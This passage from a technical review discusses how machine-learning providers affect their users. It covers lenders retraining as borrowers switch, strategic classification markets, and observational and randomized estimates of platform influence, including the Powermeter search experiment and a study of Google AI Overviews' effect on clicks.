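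Lender A starts by accepting everyone with high income, and lender B everyone with high savings. The two good borrowers split their usage between the lenders. The defaulter with high income goes to A, and the one with high savings goes to B. Both lenders then retrain. All of A's borrowers have high income, so only savings separates the good borrowers from the defaulter, and it does so perfectly. A therefore switches to savings, and B switches to income for the same reason. The two defaulters then switch lenders, and the next retraining returns each lender to its original rule.

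This cycle repeats indefinitely. Each lender's new rule correctly classifies all the borrowers it has just seen, yet in every round half of each lender's business is with borrowers who will default. A rule that accepted only applicants with both high income and high savings would have classified everyone correctly.

### What memory guarantees

The remedy is to keep old data. Let $A^t$ be the usage in round $t$. A provider with memory trains on the weights

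$$M^t = \frac{A^t + r M^{t-1}}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is the strength of the memory and $r = 0$ means that the provider uses only current data. With $r = 0.5$, the current round gets a weight of 2/3, the one before it 2/9, and the one before that 2/27. Old records fade but never disappear.

After two rounds, each lender in the example has seen both defaulters. The simplest linear rule that fits every applicant in a lender's memory accepts an applicant only if income and savings add up to more than 1, so both have to be high. That rule also rejects the fifth applicant, whom neither lender has seen.

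Shekhtman and Dean prove that any memory above zero is enough for the process to end. The proof assumes that some available classifier labels everyone correctly, so a provider can always reach zero loss on all the users it remembers, however little weight they have. Once it has seen a user, it never misclassifies her again. In each round, therefore, either some user tries a provider for the first time or the process has ended. With $n$ users and $m$ providers, there are only $n \times m$ possible first tries, so the process takes at most that many rounds. At the end, every provider classifies its own users correctly, and people with negative labels have left because no provider accepts them. The proof also requires that a provider keep its current classifier unless another would fit better.

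But the theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone with a positive label is accepted. Shekhtman and Dean write that they all "may" receive positive utility, and in one of their examples, someone with a positive label is never accepted. A single provider accepts people whose feature is above 1. The population consists of one person at 5 and one at 0, who both have positive labels, and one at −5 with a negative label. Only the person at 5 uses the provider. The provider is right about her, and nothing in its data shows that it is wrong about the person at 0, so it has no reason to change and the person at 0 stays out forever.

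Whether such people are accepted can depend on how close they are to others. In another example, one provider faces a row of people with positive labels, spaced 0.7 apart. It starts by accepting only the first person. Her data lead it to accept the second, whose data lead it to accept the third, and so on to the end of the row. If the gaps were wider than 1, it would never accept anyone but the first.

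### Simulations with banknotes and bank accounts

In the simulation of the lending example, the provider models stopped changing after the second round with $r = 0.5$, and results were similar with $r = 0.1$ and $r = 1$. Shekhtman and Dean then simulated five banks that inspect genuine and forged banknotes. Each note is a "user" with four features taken from an image, and its owner takes it to whichever bank will accept it. Each bank began with one genuine and one forged note.

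Without memory, the banks' models changed irregularly for about ten rounds. After that, forged notes kept moving back and forth between two banks, while the other three stopped receiving forgeries and stopped updating. With memory, the system settled after four rounds. Every bank rejected every forgery, and the genuine notes were divided among the banks. Which bank ended up with which notes depended on the two notes each bank had started with. Settling tended to take longer with more banks.

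A third simulation used 10,000 synthetic applications for bank accounts, half of them fraudulent. The simulation kept oscillating when the five banks had no memory, but when they had memory, nothing changed after the seventh round, far sooner than the theoretical limit of 50,000 rounds.

These simulations illustrate the theorem but are a weak test of it. The bank account data did not satisfy the assumption that one classifier can be right about everyone, so Shekhtman and Dean fitted a classifier and removed the cases it got wrong, which real lenders can't do. If similar applicants sometimes repay and sometimes default, the weight given to old data matters, and the guarantee no longer holds.

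### Users who want an accurate prediction

People don't always want a favorable decision. Someone who asks a music service for recommendations wants it to be right. In *A Market for Accuracy*, each user picks at random among the providers that predict her label correctly. With two providers, provider $i$'s market share is

$$\mu_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_i + \delta_{ij})$$

where $a_i$ is the share of users it gets right, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the share that it gets right and its rival gets wrong.

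A less accurate model can therefore win more users. Suppose model A is correct for 80% of users and model B for 70%, and both are correct for the same 55%. If both providers use A, each gets 40% of the users. If one changes to B, its share rises to 42.5% and its rival's to 52.5%. The share of users for whom at least one provider is correct rises from 80% to 95%. When the two providers choose from the same models, neither ends up with more than twice the other's share.

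The experiments included data on rearrests from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. With two providers, about 85% of users found at least one that predicted their outcome correctly. This share rose to 95% with three providers and 100% with five. Better data sometimes lowered it. With two providers, the share was 100% when their models used only two features but 84% when they used all of them, because weaker models make more varied mistakes. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) reports the same kind of reversal in a different setting.

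All the providers in *A Market for Accuracy* can train on data about the whole population. The results can be much worse when providers see only their own users. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each user follows a fixed preference for one provider with probability $\tau$, and otherwise chooses the provider that predicts best for her. A provider gets better at serving its existing users, which makes it less attractive to everyone else, so it never gets the data it would need to serve them. The paper calls this the overspecialization trap. When $\tau$ is at least one half, it constructs markets in which a provider's average loss over the whole population becomes arbitrarily high, even though a good model for everyone exists.

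The proposed remedy is to let a provider query its rivals' models and train partly on their outputs. This works if the rivals' models are informative enough, for example if one rival is a known market leader. In simulations with film ratings, census records and Amazon reviews, this method closed most of the gap that ordinary training had left.

A provider in this position can't detect the problem from its own accuracy. Suppose 100 people have identical features and 70 of them have positive labels. If people choose only by accuracy, a provider that predicts "positive" for all of them will lose the other 30 to a rival that predicts "negative". The provider will then see only the 70 people it predicts correctly, so its model will appear perfectly accurate. In the lending example the opposite happened, because the lender's mistakes attracted people with negative labels.

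### When a market sets the price of manipulation

The strategic classification models described so far treat the cost of manipulation as fixed. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, point out that the classifier can affect this cost. For example, universities that rely on test scores create demand for preparation courses, and the price of the courses depends on how much the scores count.

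The model has one provider and a separate seller for each feature. Each user has a budget and buys the cheapest combination of features that gets her over the classifier's threshold. Nobody buys a feature that costs more than another for the same gain in score, so in equilibrium the price of each feature is proportional to its weight in the classifier. The sellers choose the overall price level that brings in the most revenue.

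This weakens the usual defense against manipulation, which is to raise the threshold. Suppose three applicants are 10, 20 and 40 points short of a lender's threshold, and each can spend $400. Sellers earn the most by charging $10 a point, because all three applicants then buy the points they need, for a total of $700. If the lender raises its threshold by 10 points, the third applicant would need $500 at the old price and would give up. But sellers now earn the most at $8 a point, and at that price all three still qualify.

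Users' budgets also affect who is accepted. If the people whom the provider wants to reject hold most of the money, sellers will set prices that those people can afford, and many will be accepted. Sommer and colleagues find that a classifier stays accurate only if it associates acceptance with large budgets, so training tends to favor richer users, which is hard to justify.

The result depends on sellers not undercutting one another. Their features are interchangeable to a buyer and cost nothing to produce, so price competition would drive the price to zero, as in Bertrand's model. Sommer and colleagues assume that the sellers coordinate to prevent this and that the provider can foresee the prices. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops the second assumption and studies a provider that is unsure how its current classifier will affect the future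 cost of gaming.

### Many providers retraining at once

Narang and colleagues, who ran the ride-hailing simulation, also gave a condition under which retraining settles when several providers do it at once. For each provider $i$, let $\rho_i$ measure how strongly its data react to the deployed models, relative to how sharply its loss curves. Retraining converges if

$$\sqrt{\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_n^2} < 1$$

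If every provider has a ratio of 0.5, the condition holds for three providers but not for four. It is sufficient but not necessary, so four providers might still settle. It also requires the data to change smoothly with the models. Switching often violates this requirement, because a tiny change in one lender's approval threshold can send a whole group of applicants to another lender.

Without such a condition, the models can behave erratically. In a simulation by Piliouras and Yu, the forecasters' shared model is a single number between 0 and 1, the weight on one of two features, and its stable value is 0.7. With a combined influence of 14 and an adjustment speed of 0.05, the model never settles. Starting from 0.2, their equation gives 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98. At half that speed, values near 0.7 would converge to it. The features are fixed in this simulation and only the outcome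 reacts, so neither switching nor manipulation causes the instability.

Keeping old data also helps in this wider class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example that can be read as a traffic forecast. If an app puts the chance of congestion at one half or less, drivers take the road and it fills up. If the forecast is higher, they avoid the road and it stays clear. An app that retrains only on the latest day alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. One that averages all past days forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half.

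A general version of the result holds for any number of providers, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm's average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The models deployed along the way are then approximately stable when taken together, meaning no provider would have done much better by using one fixed model on the data it received. The theorem requires no assumptions about how people react, so it covers switching, manipulation and any mixture of the two.

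The guarantee is fairly weak, however. Stability holds if a provider picks a model at random from the collection, but not necessarily if it uses the latest one. Each provider's model also only has to do well on the data that provider received, so a lender that has shut out good borrowers, or a provider in the overspecialization trap, can meet the condition.

### Does manipulation fall when people can also switch?

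No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to let users both switch providers and change their features, so the closest answer still comes from the 2022 model of two competing providers. In that model, competition can leave the amount of manipulation unchanged or even increase it. Two related works don't settle how competition affects manipulation. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), people decide whether to apply, but there is only one classifier. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines whether people game more when everyone uses the same algorithm. It concludes that the effect can go either way, because a single algorithm gives people a single target, but having many can also encourage gaming.

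The lending example suggests that switching may postpone manipulation. At first, the defaulter with high income had no reason to change anything, because lender A accepted her. Once both lenders also demand savings, switching no longer gets her a loan, and she will raise her savings if that costs less than a loan is worth to her. Shekhtman and Dean describe their own model in similar terms. In the short run, forgers take their notes to whichever bank fails to spot them, and they make better forgeries later, when no bank will take the old ones.

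Manipulation could also prevent convergence. If the defaulter makes herself look exactly like the good borrowers, no classifier can classify everyone correctly, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

### Who is in the data, and what they look like

Switching changes which people are in a provider's data, while manipulation changes the features recorded for them, but the resulting records may look the same. If a lender raises its minimum score from 620 to 650 and its applicants' average score rises by 15 points, people with low scores may have gone to a rival or paid to raise their scores. Finding out which happened requires following the same people over time, including those who left.

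Switching and changing features also count differently toward performative power. As with the viewer who left for a rival video site, switching counts only if the data are the provider's own records. Features are fixed in the strategic usage model, so a provider's power over them is zero by assumption, even for a monopoly. *A Market for Accuracy* makes a similar point about its own model, where competition changes which users are worth pursuing but has no "real" effect on the population.

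The difference also affects retraining. When people only switch providers, old records still describe them accurately, which is why memory works so well for Shekhtman and Dean. But if people manipulate their features, a score of 650 from before they learned to inflate their scores is better evidence of repayment than a 650 today, so a lender that pools old and new scores will be too optimistic about new applicants.

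## Observational studies: estimating influence without an experiment

Models of strategic users and competing providers derive performative power from assumptions about behavior. A randomized experiment is the most reliable way to estimate it for a real provider, but outsiders can rarely run one on that provider's users, and experimenting on people without their consent is controversial. Researchers can instead search existing records for changes in the provider's actions that are almost as good as random.

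### Swapping the top two items

Researchers have often measured how much more attention an item gets at the top of a page. Hardt and colleagues proposed the discrete display design to turn these position effects into lower bounds on performative power.

Suppose a page has two display slots. The provider's algorithm scores every item for each viewer and shows the two items with the highest scores, the higher one first. A viewer's data are the probabilities of consuming each item or nothing. The action set contains all scores that differ from the current ones by at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores. Exchanging a viewer's top two scores changes neither by more than $\delta$, so the set includes an action that swaps the top two items for every viewer at once. The average distance this swap moves viewers' data is a lower bound on $P$.

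Let $Y_0(u)$ be 1 if viewer $u$ consumes the usual top item when it is in the first slot, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_1(u)$ be the same for when that item is in the second slot. Theorem 8 is:

$$P \ge \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[Y_1(u) - Y_0(u)\big]\right|$$

The right-hand side is the position effect. Suppose a viewer picks the top video 30% of the time, the second video 20% of the time and neither 50% of the time. After the swap, these figures are 22%, 27% and 51%. The position effect is 0.08, but the distance is $0.08 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.16$. Because probabilities add up to 1, the other changes must offset the change for the top item, so the distance is always at least twice that change. The bound in Theorem 8 could therefore be twice as high.

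The action set may be larger than it sounds, since a single viewer with a strong favorite makes $\delta$ large for everyone. This doesn't affect the bound, which holds for any action set that includes the swap.

A more serious difficulty is that most studies measure what happens when one viewer's page changes, while the action in the theorem changes everyone's page. The individual effects add up to the effect of the whole action only if one viewer's page doesn't affect what another viewer consumes. Hardt and colleagues assume this, but the assumption would fail on a hotel booking site, for example. Moving a small hotel to the top for one traveler may win it a booking, but doing so for every traveler would fill the hotel and send the remaining travelers back to its competitor. The position effect would then overstate what the swap can do, and the lower bound could be too high. On a site that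 displays view counts, the error could go the other way, because each extra view may attract more viewers.

### Search ads that barely won the top slot

Hardt and colleagues applied the theorem to Narayanan and Kalyanam's (2015) study of search advertising, *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*. Search engines auction ad slots. Google ranked advertisers by AdRank, a score equal to the advertiser's bid multiplied by a measure of the ad's quality.

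Comparing how often people click on ads in the first and second slots gives a biased estimate of the effect of position, because the ads differ in other ways. In a patent application, *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, Kalyanam and Narayanan (2013) explain that the bias can go in either direction. If an advertiser raises its bids whenever sales go up, its ads reach the top slot when people were more likely to click anyway. If it cuts its bids during a catalog promotion, it may get many clicks in a low slot. An advertiser can't solve the problem by randomizing its own bids, because its position also depends on its rivals' bids, which may reflect the rivals' own promotions.

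Their solution is regression discontinuity, a method that applies when a score determines who gets a treatment. Here the score is the difference between the AdRanks of two neighboring advertisers. When this difference rises from just below zero to just above it, the ad moves from the second slot to the first, but nothing else about the ad or the people searching changes abruptly. Advertisers don't see their rivals' AdRanks, so they can't arrange to finish just ahead. The order of two ads with nearly equal AdRanks is therefore close to random, and any jump in clicks at zero is the effect of position.

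To estimate the jump, the researchers fit a straight line on each side of zero, using only observations close to it:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 m + b_3\, mT + k$$

Here $y$ is the click-through rate, $m$ is the difference in AdRank, and $T$ is 1 if the ad is in the first slot and 0 if it is in the second. The term $k$ gives each keyword its own average rate. At $m = 0$ the two lines are $b_1$ apart, so $b_1$ is the position effect.

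Normally only the search engine sees the AdRanks of both advertisers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the data came from four competing firms, the largest of which had acquired the other three. The firms kept separate advertising strategies for a time, so the researchers could see both AdRanks when two of them competed.

Showing an ad in the first slot rather than the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average click-through rate of 0.0233. Treating each search as a separate viewer, Hardt and colleagues conclude that $P \ge 0.0048$. A simple comparison of averages would have suggested a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kalyanam found position effects only at some positions on the page.

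### How to read a bound of 0.0048

The number is small mainly because people seldom click on these ads. If the click-through rate in the first slot is about 0.028, even hiding the ad completely could not lower it by more than that. The relative change is more informative. An advertiser that moved from the first slot to the second would lose about 17% of its clicks. Hardt and colleagues conclude from this relative change that the search engine has a substantial ability to shape which ads people click on.

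The small bound comes from one mild action, so it doesn't show that the search engine has little power. It also doesn't show harm, since the two ads may have been equally useful to the person searching.

The theorem in Hardt and colleagues' paper requires the position effect averaged over all searches, but regression discontinuity estimates it only where two ads are nearly tied. Their claim that the estimate corresponds exactly to the effect in the theorem is therefore too strong. The effect may differ where one ad is far ahead. Narayanan and Kalyanam found that position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for people with little experience of the advertiser under that keyword, and less on weekends and for searches that named a brand or product. Without assumptions about the other searches, the bound must be multiplied by the share of searches that are near ties. If that share were a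 tenth, the guaranteed bound over all searches would be 0.00048.

The effect could also fade if the search engine kept swapping the ads. Kalyanam and Narayanan suggest that people may click on top ads because they have learned that these are usually the most relevant. If the better match always came second, people might learn to look there.

### When the provider reacts to its users

A position effect concerns one page at one moment, but influence can also build up over time. A video site recommends cooking videos, people watch more of them, and the site then recommends even more. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Gary Cheng, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner study when an investigator can measure this influence from records alone. The 2023 version calls this influence the steerability of consumption, meaning the difference in average consumption if the provider takes one action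 instead of another.

They treat the provider and the user as a dynamical system, in which each week's state depends on the week before:

$$w_t = f(w_{t-1}) + g(a_{t-1}) + e_t, \qquad a_t = h(w_t) + r(a_{t-1})$$

In the video example, $w_t$ is the time someone spends on cooking videos in week $t$, and $a_t$ is the number of cooking videos the site recommends. The shock $e_t$ stands for outside events such as news or a new trend. The function $f$ describes habit, and $g$ is the influence the investigator wants to measure. The function $h$ describes how the site's algorithm responds to viewing, and $r$ describes how it carries over some of its earlier recommendations.

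People who get many cooking recommendations also watch many cooking videos, partly because the site recommends them to people who already like cooking. Earlier viewing is therefore a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The usual remedy is to compare people with the same history who received different recommendations. This requires overlap, meaning that some people with each history must have received each recommendation. As with the lender that used a fixed formula, an algorithm that treats people with identical histories alike leaves nobody to compare. Randomness in the recommendations helps less as the history gets longer, because fewer people share it.

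The model avoids this problem because only the latest week matters directly. Researchers only need to compare people who watched the same amount last week, even if their earlier viewing and recommendations differed. Their latest recommendations can still differ because the algorithm carries over some of the earlier ones.

Suppose that each extra hour of viewing adds 0.3 hours the next week out of habit, and each extra recommendation adds 0.1 hours. The site makes two extra recommendations for each extra hour watched, plus half of last week's extra recommendations. Ana has an outside shock of two hours in week 1, and Ben has one of an hour in week 2. The table shows how far each is above their usual level:

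| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing in week 1 (hours) | 2 | 0 |
| Recommendations in week 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Viewing in week 2 (hours) | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendations in week 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Viewing in week 3 (hours) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben both watch one extra hour in week 2, but Ana gets two more recommendations than Ben and watches 0.2 hours more in week 3. An investigator who compares them will correctly conclude that each recommendation adds 0.1 hours.

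This comparison needs shocks in both weeks. If shocks occurred only in week 1, everyone would resemble Ana, with four extra recommendations for every extra hour in week 2 and 0.7 hours of extra viewing in week 3. An investigator with data from weeks 2 and 3 could attribute the 0.7 hours to habit, to recommendations or to any mix of the two. If shocks occurred only in week 2, everyone would resemble Ben, and the same problem would arise.

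Theorem 1 of *Causal Inference out of Control* generalizes this argument. Shocks in two consecutive periods identify the effect if the shocks can be of any size and the provider's actions respond fully enough to consumption. One shock is not enough in general. The 2024 version of the paper makes a weaker claim about this than the first version did, and proves only that one shock fails in some systems.

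If all the relationships are linear, an investigator with longer records may need only one shock. Let $A$ be the effect of habit and $B$ the effect of one recommendation. Ana's viewing in week 2 gives $2A + 4B = 1$, and her viewing in week 3 gives $A + 4B = 0.7$, so $A = 0.3$ and $B = 0.1$. The two effects can be separated because the ratio of recommendations to viewing changed between the two weeks. If the site ignored its earlier recommendations, the ratio would always be two to one, and the longer record would add no information.

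The method also requires that shocks in different weeks be unrelated, which is a strong assumption about news and trends. Suppose Ana's two extra hours were the start of a lasting interest in cooking. She would then have watched more than Ben in week 3 even with the same recommendations, and the investigator would mistake the effect of her new interest for an effect of the recommendations. The researchers argue that each week's data can include such interests, for instance by recording the share of a person's past clicks in each category. That helps with interests that show up in the records, but each added variable makes overlap harder to achieve.

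### Avocado prices and a simulated recommender

To see whether a short history is a reasonable compromise, the researchers turned to avocado sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018. Price took the place of the provider's action, and the number of avocados sold took the place of consumption. They divided prices into high and low at about $1.14 and did the same for sales at about 3.3 million avocados. Then they estimated sales at each price level while adjusting for more and more past sales:

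| Past periods adjusted for | Estimate at a high price (log of sales) | Estimate at a low price (log of sales) | Histories without a high price | Histories without a low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.95 | 15.11 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 14.96 | 15.11 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | undefined | 15.10 | 5 of 31 | 0 of 31 |
| 7 | undefined | undefined | 36 of 89 | 16 of 89 |
| 9 | undefined | undefined | 73 of 145 | 40 of 145 |

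Using one past period of sales, the estimates imply that people buy about 15% fewer avocados at a high price than at a low one. Using nine periods, 145 of the 512 possible sequences of high and low sales occurred. For half of those 145, the price was never high, so the data can't show what a high price would have done. These sequences make up about 26% of the observations, which is too many to ignore.

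The estimates hardly change when the history is extended from one period to three, which suggests that a short history loses little here. But nobody knows the true effect, so the study cannot show that the estimates are correct. For instance, if an approaching holiday raised both demand and prices, adjusting for past sales might not remove the bias. The study also tests the method on avocado prices, not on a digital service. No single algorithm sets those prices, so one cannot check whether the "provider" responds to consumption as the theorem requires.

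The 2024 version adds a test on a simulated recommender system with 2,000 users and 1,000 items, where the true values are roughly known. Users rate an item one point higher if any of their last three recommendations was on the same topic. When recommendations were random, the true average rating for one user and topic was 4.65, and adjusting for a single past rating gave an estimate of about 4.6. With a recommender that learned from ratings, the true average was 4.76 and the estimate was about 4.7. Adjusting for three past ratings would have been correct in theory because it matched the users' actual memory, but it gave no estimate because 4 of the 27 histories still had no data after 751 rounds. The test was easy because the simulated users had fixed tastes and no outside interests.

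### When users choose for themselves

In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) checked observational estimates against randomized experiments on real Twitter users. They studied four features that users could switch off: personalized push notifications, personalized emails, the personalized timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. Each study involved millions of users.

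Twitter had randomly assigned users to a control group, which never got the feature, or a treatment group, which got it by default. Between 1% and 10% of the treatment group opted out. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of being offered the feature, and dividing this by the share of the treatment group who kept it gives the effect on those people. For the observational estimates, Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people who had kept the feature with people who had switched it off, since an investigator would normally have only their data without an experiment.

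They tried four methods: a simple difference in averages, matching people on three characteristics, and two ways of adjusting for twelve characteristics, such as account age and number of followers. For the notifications, emails and timeline, all four methods indicated that personalization reduced the time people spent on Twitter, but the experiments showed an increase. For the quality filter, all four correctly indicated that people blocked fewer strangers, but overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

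A few very active users can reverse the sign of an observational estimate. Suppose the treatment group averages 30 minutes a day and the control group 29, and 5% of the treatment group opt out. The true effect on those who keep the feature is $1/0.95$, or about 1.05 minutes. But if the people who opt out are heavy users who average 50 minutes with or without the feature, those who keep it average only about 29. Comparing those who keep the feature with those who opt out would then give an estimated effect of about −21 minutes a day.

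Milli and colleagues suspected that experienced, active users were more likely to change their settings, and adjusted for signs of experience and activity. They also suggest that a preference for an unpersonalized service may have led people both to opt out and to use the service more. Researchers usually check whether the two groups look similar after weighting. These groups did on almost all the recorded characteristics, yet the estimates were still badly wrong. Milli and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people are given control partly because nobody can model their preferences adequately, but a valid observational comparison usually requires such a model.

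These failures are less of a concern for the search advertising study. When two ads are nearly tied, the auction determines which comes first, and the person searching doesn't influence the order. Milli and colleagues explicitly exempt regression discontinuity from their criticism for this kind of reason. But the same design limits the result to near ties among a few advertisers.

Steerability is a less clear case. The provider chooses the recommendations, so users do not select their treatment directly as they did on Twitter. But their viewing influences what the site recommends, and the method works only if the data capture every lasting preference that affects both viewing and recommendations. If Ana could switch off cooking recommendations whenever she was tired of them, her choice would help predict next week's viewing in a way that last week's hours did not. The investigator would then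 face much the same problem as on Twitter, no matter how many outside shocks there were.

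## Randomized experiments: rearranging search results and social feeds

The near ties in search ad auctions let researchers estimate the effect of position for a few advertisers. A randomized experiment can measure this effect for ordinary searches, but normally only the search engine can run one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues got around this by altering the page on the user's computer, after the search engine had sent it but before the user saw it. Other researchers have used the same approach to study AI-written answers and social media feeds.

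### How Powermeter works

Their tool, Powermeter, is an extension for the Chrome browser. When someone searches on Google or Bing, the extension hides the page, picks an arrangement at random, applies it and then shows the page. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. Powermeter can hide or reorder what the search engine sent, but it never adds anything. In the control arrangement the page stays as it is. The six altered arrangements are:

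- swap the first and second ordinary results
- swap the first and third
- swap the second and third
- hide the shopping boxes, which are panels of product offers
- hide the shopping boxes and the ads at the top of the page
- hide the boxes and ads, and also swap the first two results

Someone who reloads the page or repeats a search gets the same arrangement again. Otherwise, a user who didn't see her usual result first could reload until it came back, and her click would be recorded under the wrong arrangement.

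The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, who made 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped each participant's first four days, in case knowing about the study changed how people behaved at first. They also dropped clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google. To protect privacy, Powermeter recorded the position and type of each clicked link, but not the search query or the website visited.

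### From clicks to a lower bound

Let $c_i$ be the result that normally appears in position $i$, and let $a_0$ be the search engine's own arrangement. The performativity gap of another arrangement $a$ is the change it causes in the share of searches that lead to a click on $c_i$:

$$\delta^i(a) = \Pr[\text{click on } c_i \text{ under } a] - \Pr[\text{click on } c_i \text{ under } a_0]$$

Random assignment makes the gap easy to estimate, because one can simply subtract the click rate in the control group from the click rate under $a$. If the data for each search record only whether the person clicked the usual first result, then

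$$P \ge \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big|\delta^1(a)\big|$$

This extends Hardt and colleagues' result for swapping two items to any set of arrangements. The printed theorem omits the absolute value, though the proof includes it. The absolute value is needed because the gap is negative for a result that moves down the page, and a negative lower bound would be trivial since $P$ is never below zero.

Like any difference between averages, the gap can understate the average distance, because opposite changes cancel out in it.

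Algorithmic distortion is the share of its clicks that a result loses, calculated as the size of the gap divided by the original click rate. It is often easier to interpret than the gap, since a loss of 2 percentage points matters far more for a result that started at 4% than for one that started at 40%.

### What happened to the first result

On Google, moving the first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, a gap of −0.19 and a distortion of 44%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place. Moving the first result down two places produced a gap of −0.27, a loss of more than half its clicks. Google's performative power over clicks on the first result was therefore at least 0.27 for the searches in the study. The search advertising study gave a bound of only 0.0048, and the relative loss was also smaller, at about 17%.

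Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked results by their latest clicks would therefore tend to keep its existing order, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. However, Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did there. Google's order thus seems to reflect relevance as well as habit, though the top result's popularity alone would not show this.

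The effect was larger for searches with more matching pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results of these searches are more alike, so people have less reason to look past the first. They do not claim that the number of pages causes the difference, since they did not randomize that number.

Ads and shopping boxes also draw clicks away from ordinary results. Powermeter could not add them to a page, so the researchers compared pages that had them with pages on which the extension had hidden them. They did this for searches that normally produce a shopping box:

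| Change to the page | Share of clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Add the box | 23% |
| Add the box and ads | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and ads, and move the result down one place | 66% |

If the first result would get 100 clicks on a page without boxes or ads, adding both removes 44 clicks, and moving the result down removes another 22.

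The 66% figure is measured against a page without ads or boxes, which is not what Google normally shows for these searches. It also rests on little data, since searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of events, or perhaps 200 clicks per arrangement. The combined change cut the click rate on these searches by 25 percentage points, so the average change over all searches is at least $0.032 \times 0.25 = 0.008$, a much lower bound than the simple swaps give. But searches with shopping boxes matter most to a price comparison site, and the researchers chose these arrangements with the European Commission's Google Shopping case in mind.

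### How far the results carry

The participants were only 85 people, whom the researchers trusted and had contacted personally or by email, so they may not be typical of search users. Each contributed more than 500 clicks on average, and one person's clicks tend to be alike, so the data are weaker evidence about people in general than the same number of clicks from more people would be. The Bing results point to an even larger effect of position, but they come from only about 600 searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge caution about them.

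Powermeter sent data only when someone clicked, so the 43% is a share of searches that ended in a click, not of all searches. If half of all searches end without a click, and the arrangement doesn't affect whether people click, the bound of 0.27 becomes about 0.13 over all searches. The comparison is no longer fair if the arrangement does affect clicking, because people who gave up after seeing an altered page are missing from the data.

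The design also requires that the arrangement of results in one search not affect what the same person does in the next. Someone who often found poor results at the top might start reading further down, even on unaltered pages. The researchers kept the changes small to prevent this, and feedback from a test round gave no sign that people noticed them. An earlier Bing experiment in the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

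Because of these precautions, the experiment could not measure whether people would leave for a rival. Powermeter picked a new arrangement for each search, so all participants saw a similar mixture over time. If a dissatisfied participant had switched to another search engine, her searches would have disappeared from every group equally, and the differences between groups would have stayed the same. Measuring departures would require giving some people worse results for weeks and tracking how much they still used the search engine.

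Powermeter's results are compatible with the theorem that two competing providers have no performative power. In that model, users respond to a stricter provider by going to its rival, but hardly anyone switches search engines in the seconds between seeing a page and clicking on it. If Google demoted a useful website permanently, some people might eventually reach it through Bing instead. Google's long-run power over visits to the website would then be smaller than the immediate loss of clicks suggests.

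### AI-written answers

In May 2024, four months after Powermeter's data end, Google added AI Overviews to its standard search page in the United States. These AI-written answers usually appear above the ordinary results and link to some of their sources. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured their effect with another Chrome extension. They recruited 1,065 people in the US in January 2026 and assigned each to one of three conditions for two weeks. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension removed any overview and moved the results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every search.

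Overviews came up in about 42% of searches. The extension could tell when Google had sent one even if it then removed it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches with and without overviews. The table gives the average number of clicks per search on links to other websites, not counting ads:

| Type of search | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| All searches with an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
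| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview to remove (groups as assigned) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Where they appeared, overviews reduced outgoing clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without an outgoing click from 54% to 72%. In a later version of the analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%. The last row of the table is a check on the design, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost alike there. People also made about as many searches with overviews as without, so fewer clicks per search meant less total outgoing traffic.

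The effect came entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Moving them down might not restore the lost clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for different kinds of questions.

An overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. This drop of about 48% is close to the 44% drop in Powermeter when the first result moved down one place. But when results swap places, another website gains many of the lost clicks, whereas an overview often leaves people with no reason to visit any website.

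A study that recorded only clicks, as Powermeter did, would have missed nearly all of this. Outgoing clicks fell by almost half with the overview, but the first result got about 38% of them either way ($0.23/0.60$ without the overview and $0.12/0.32$ with it).

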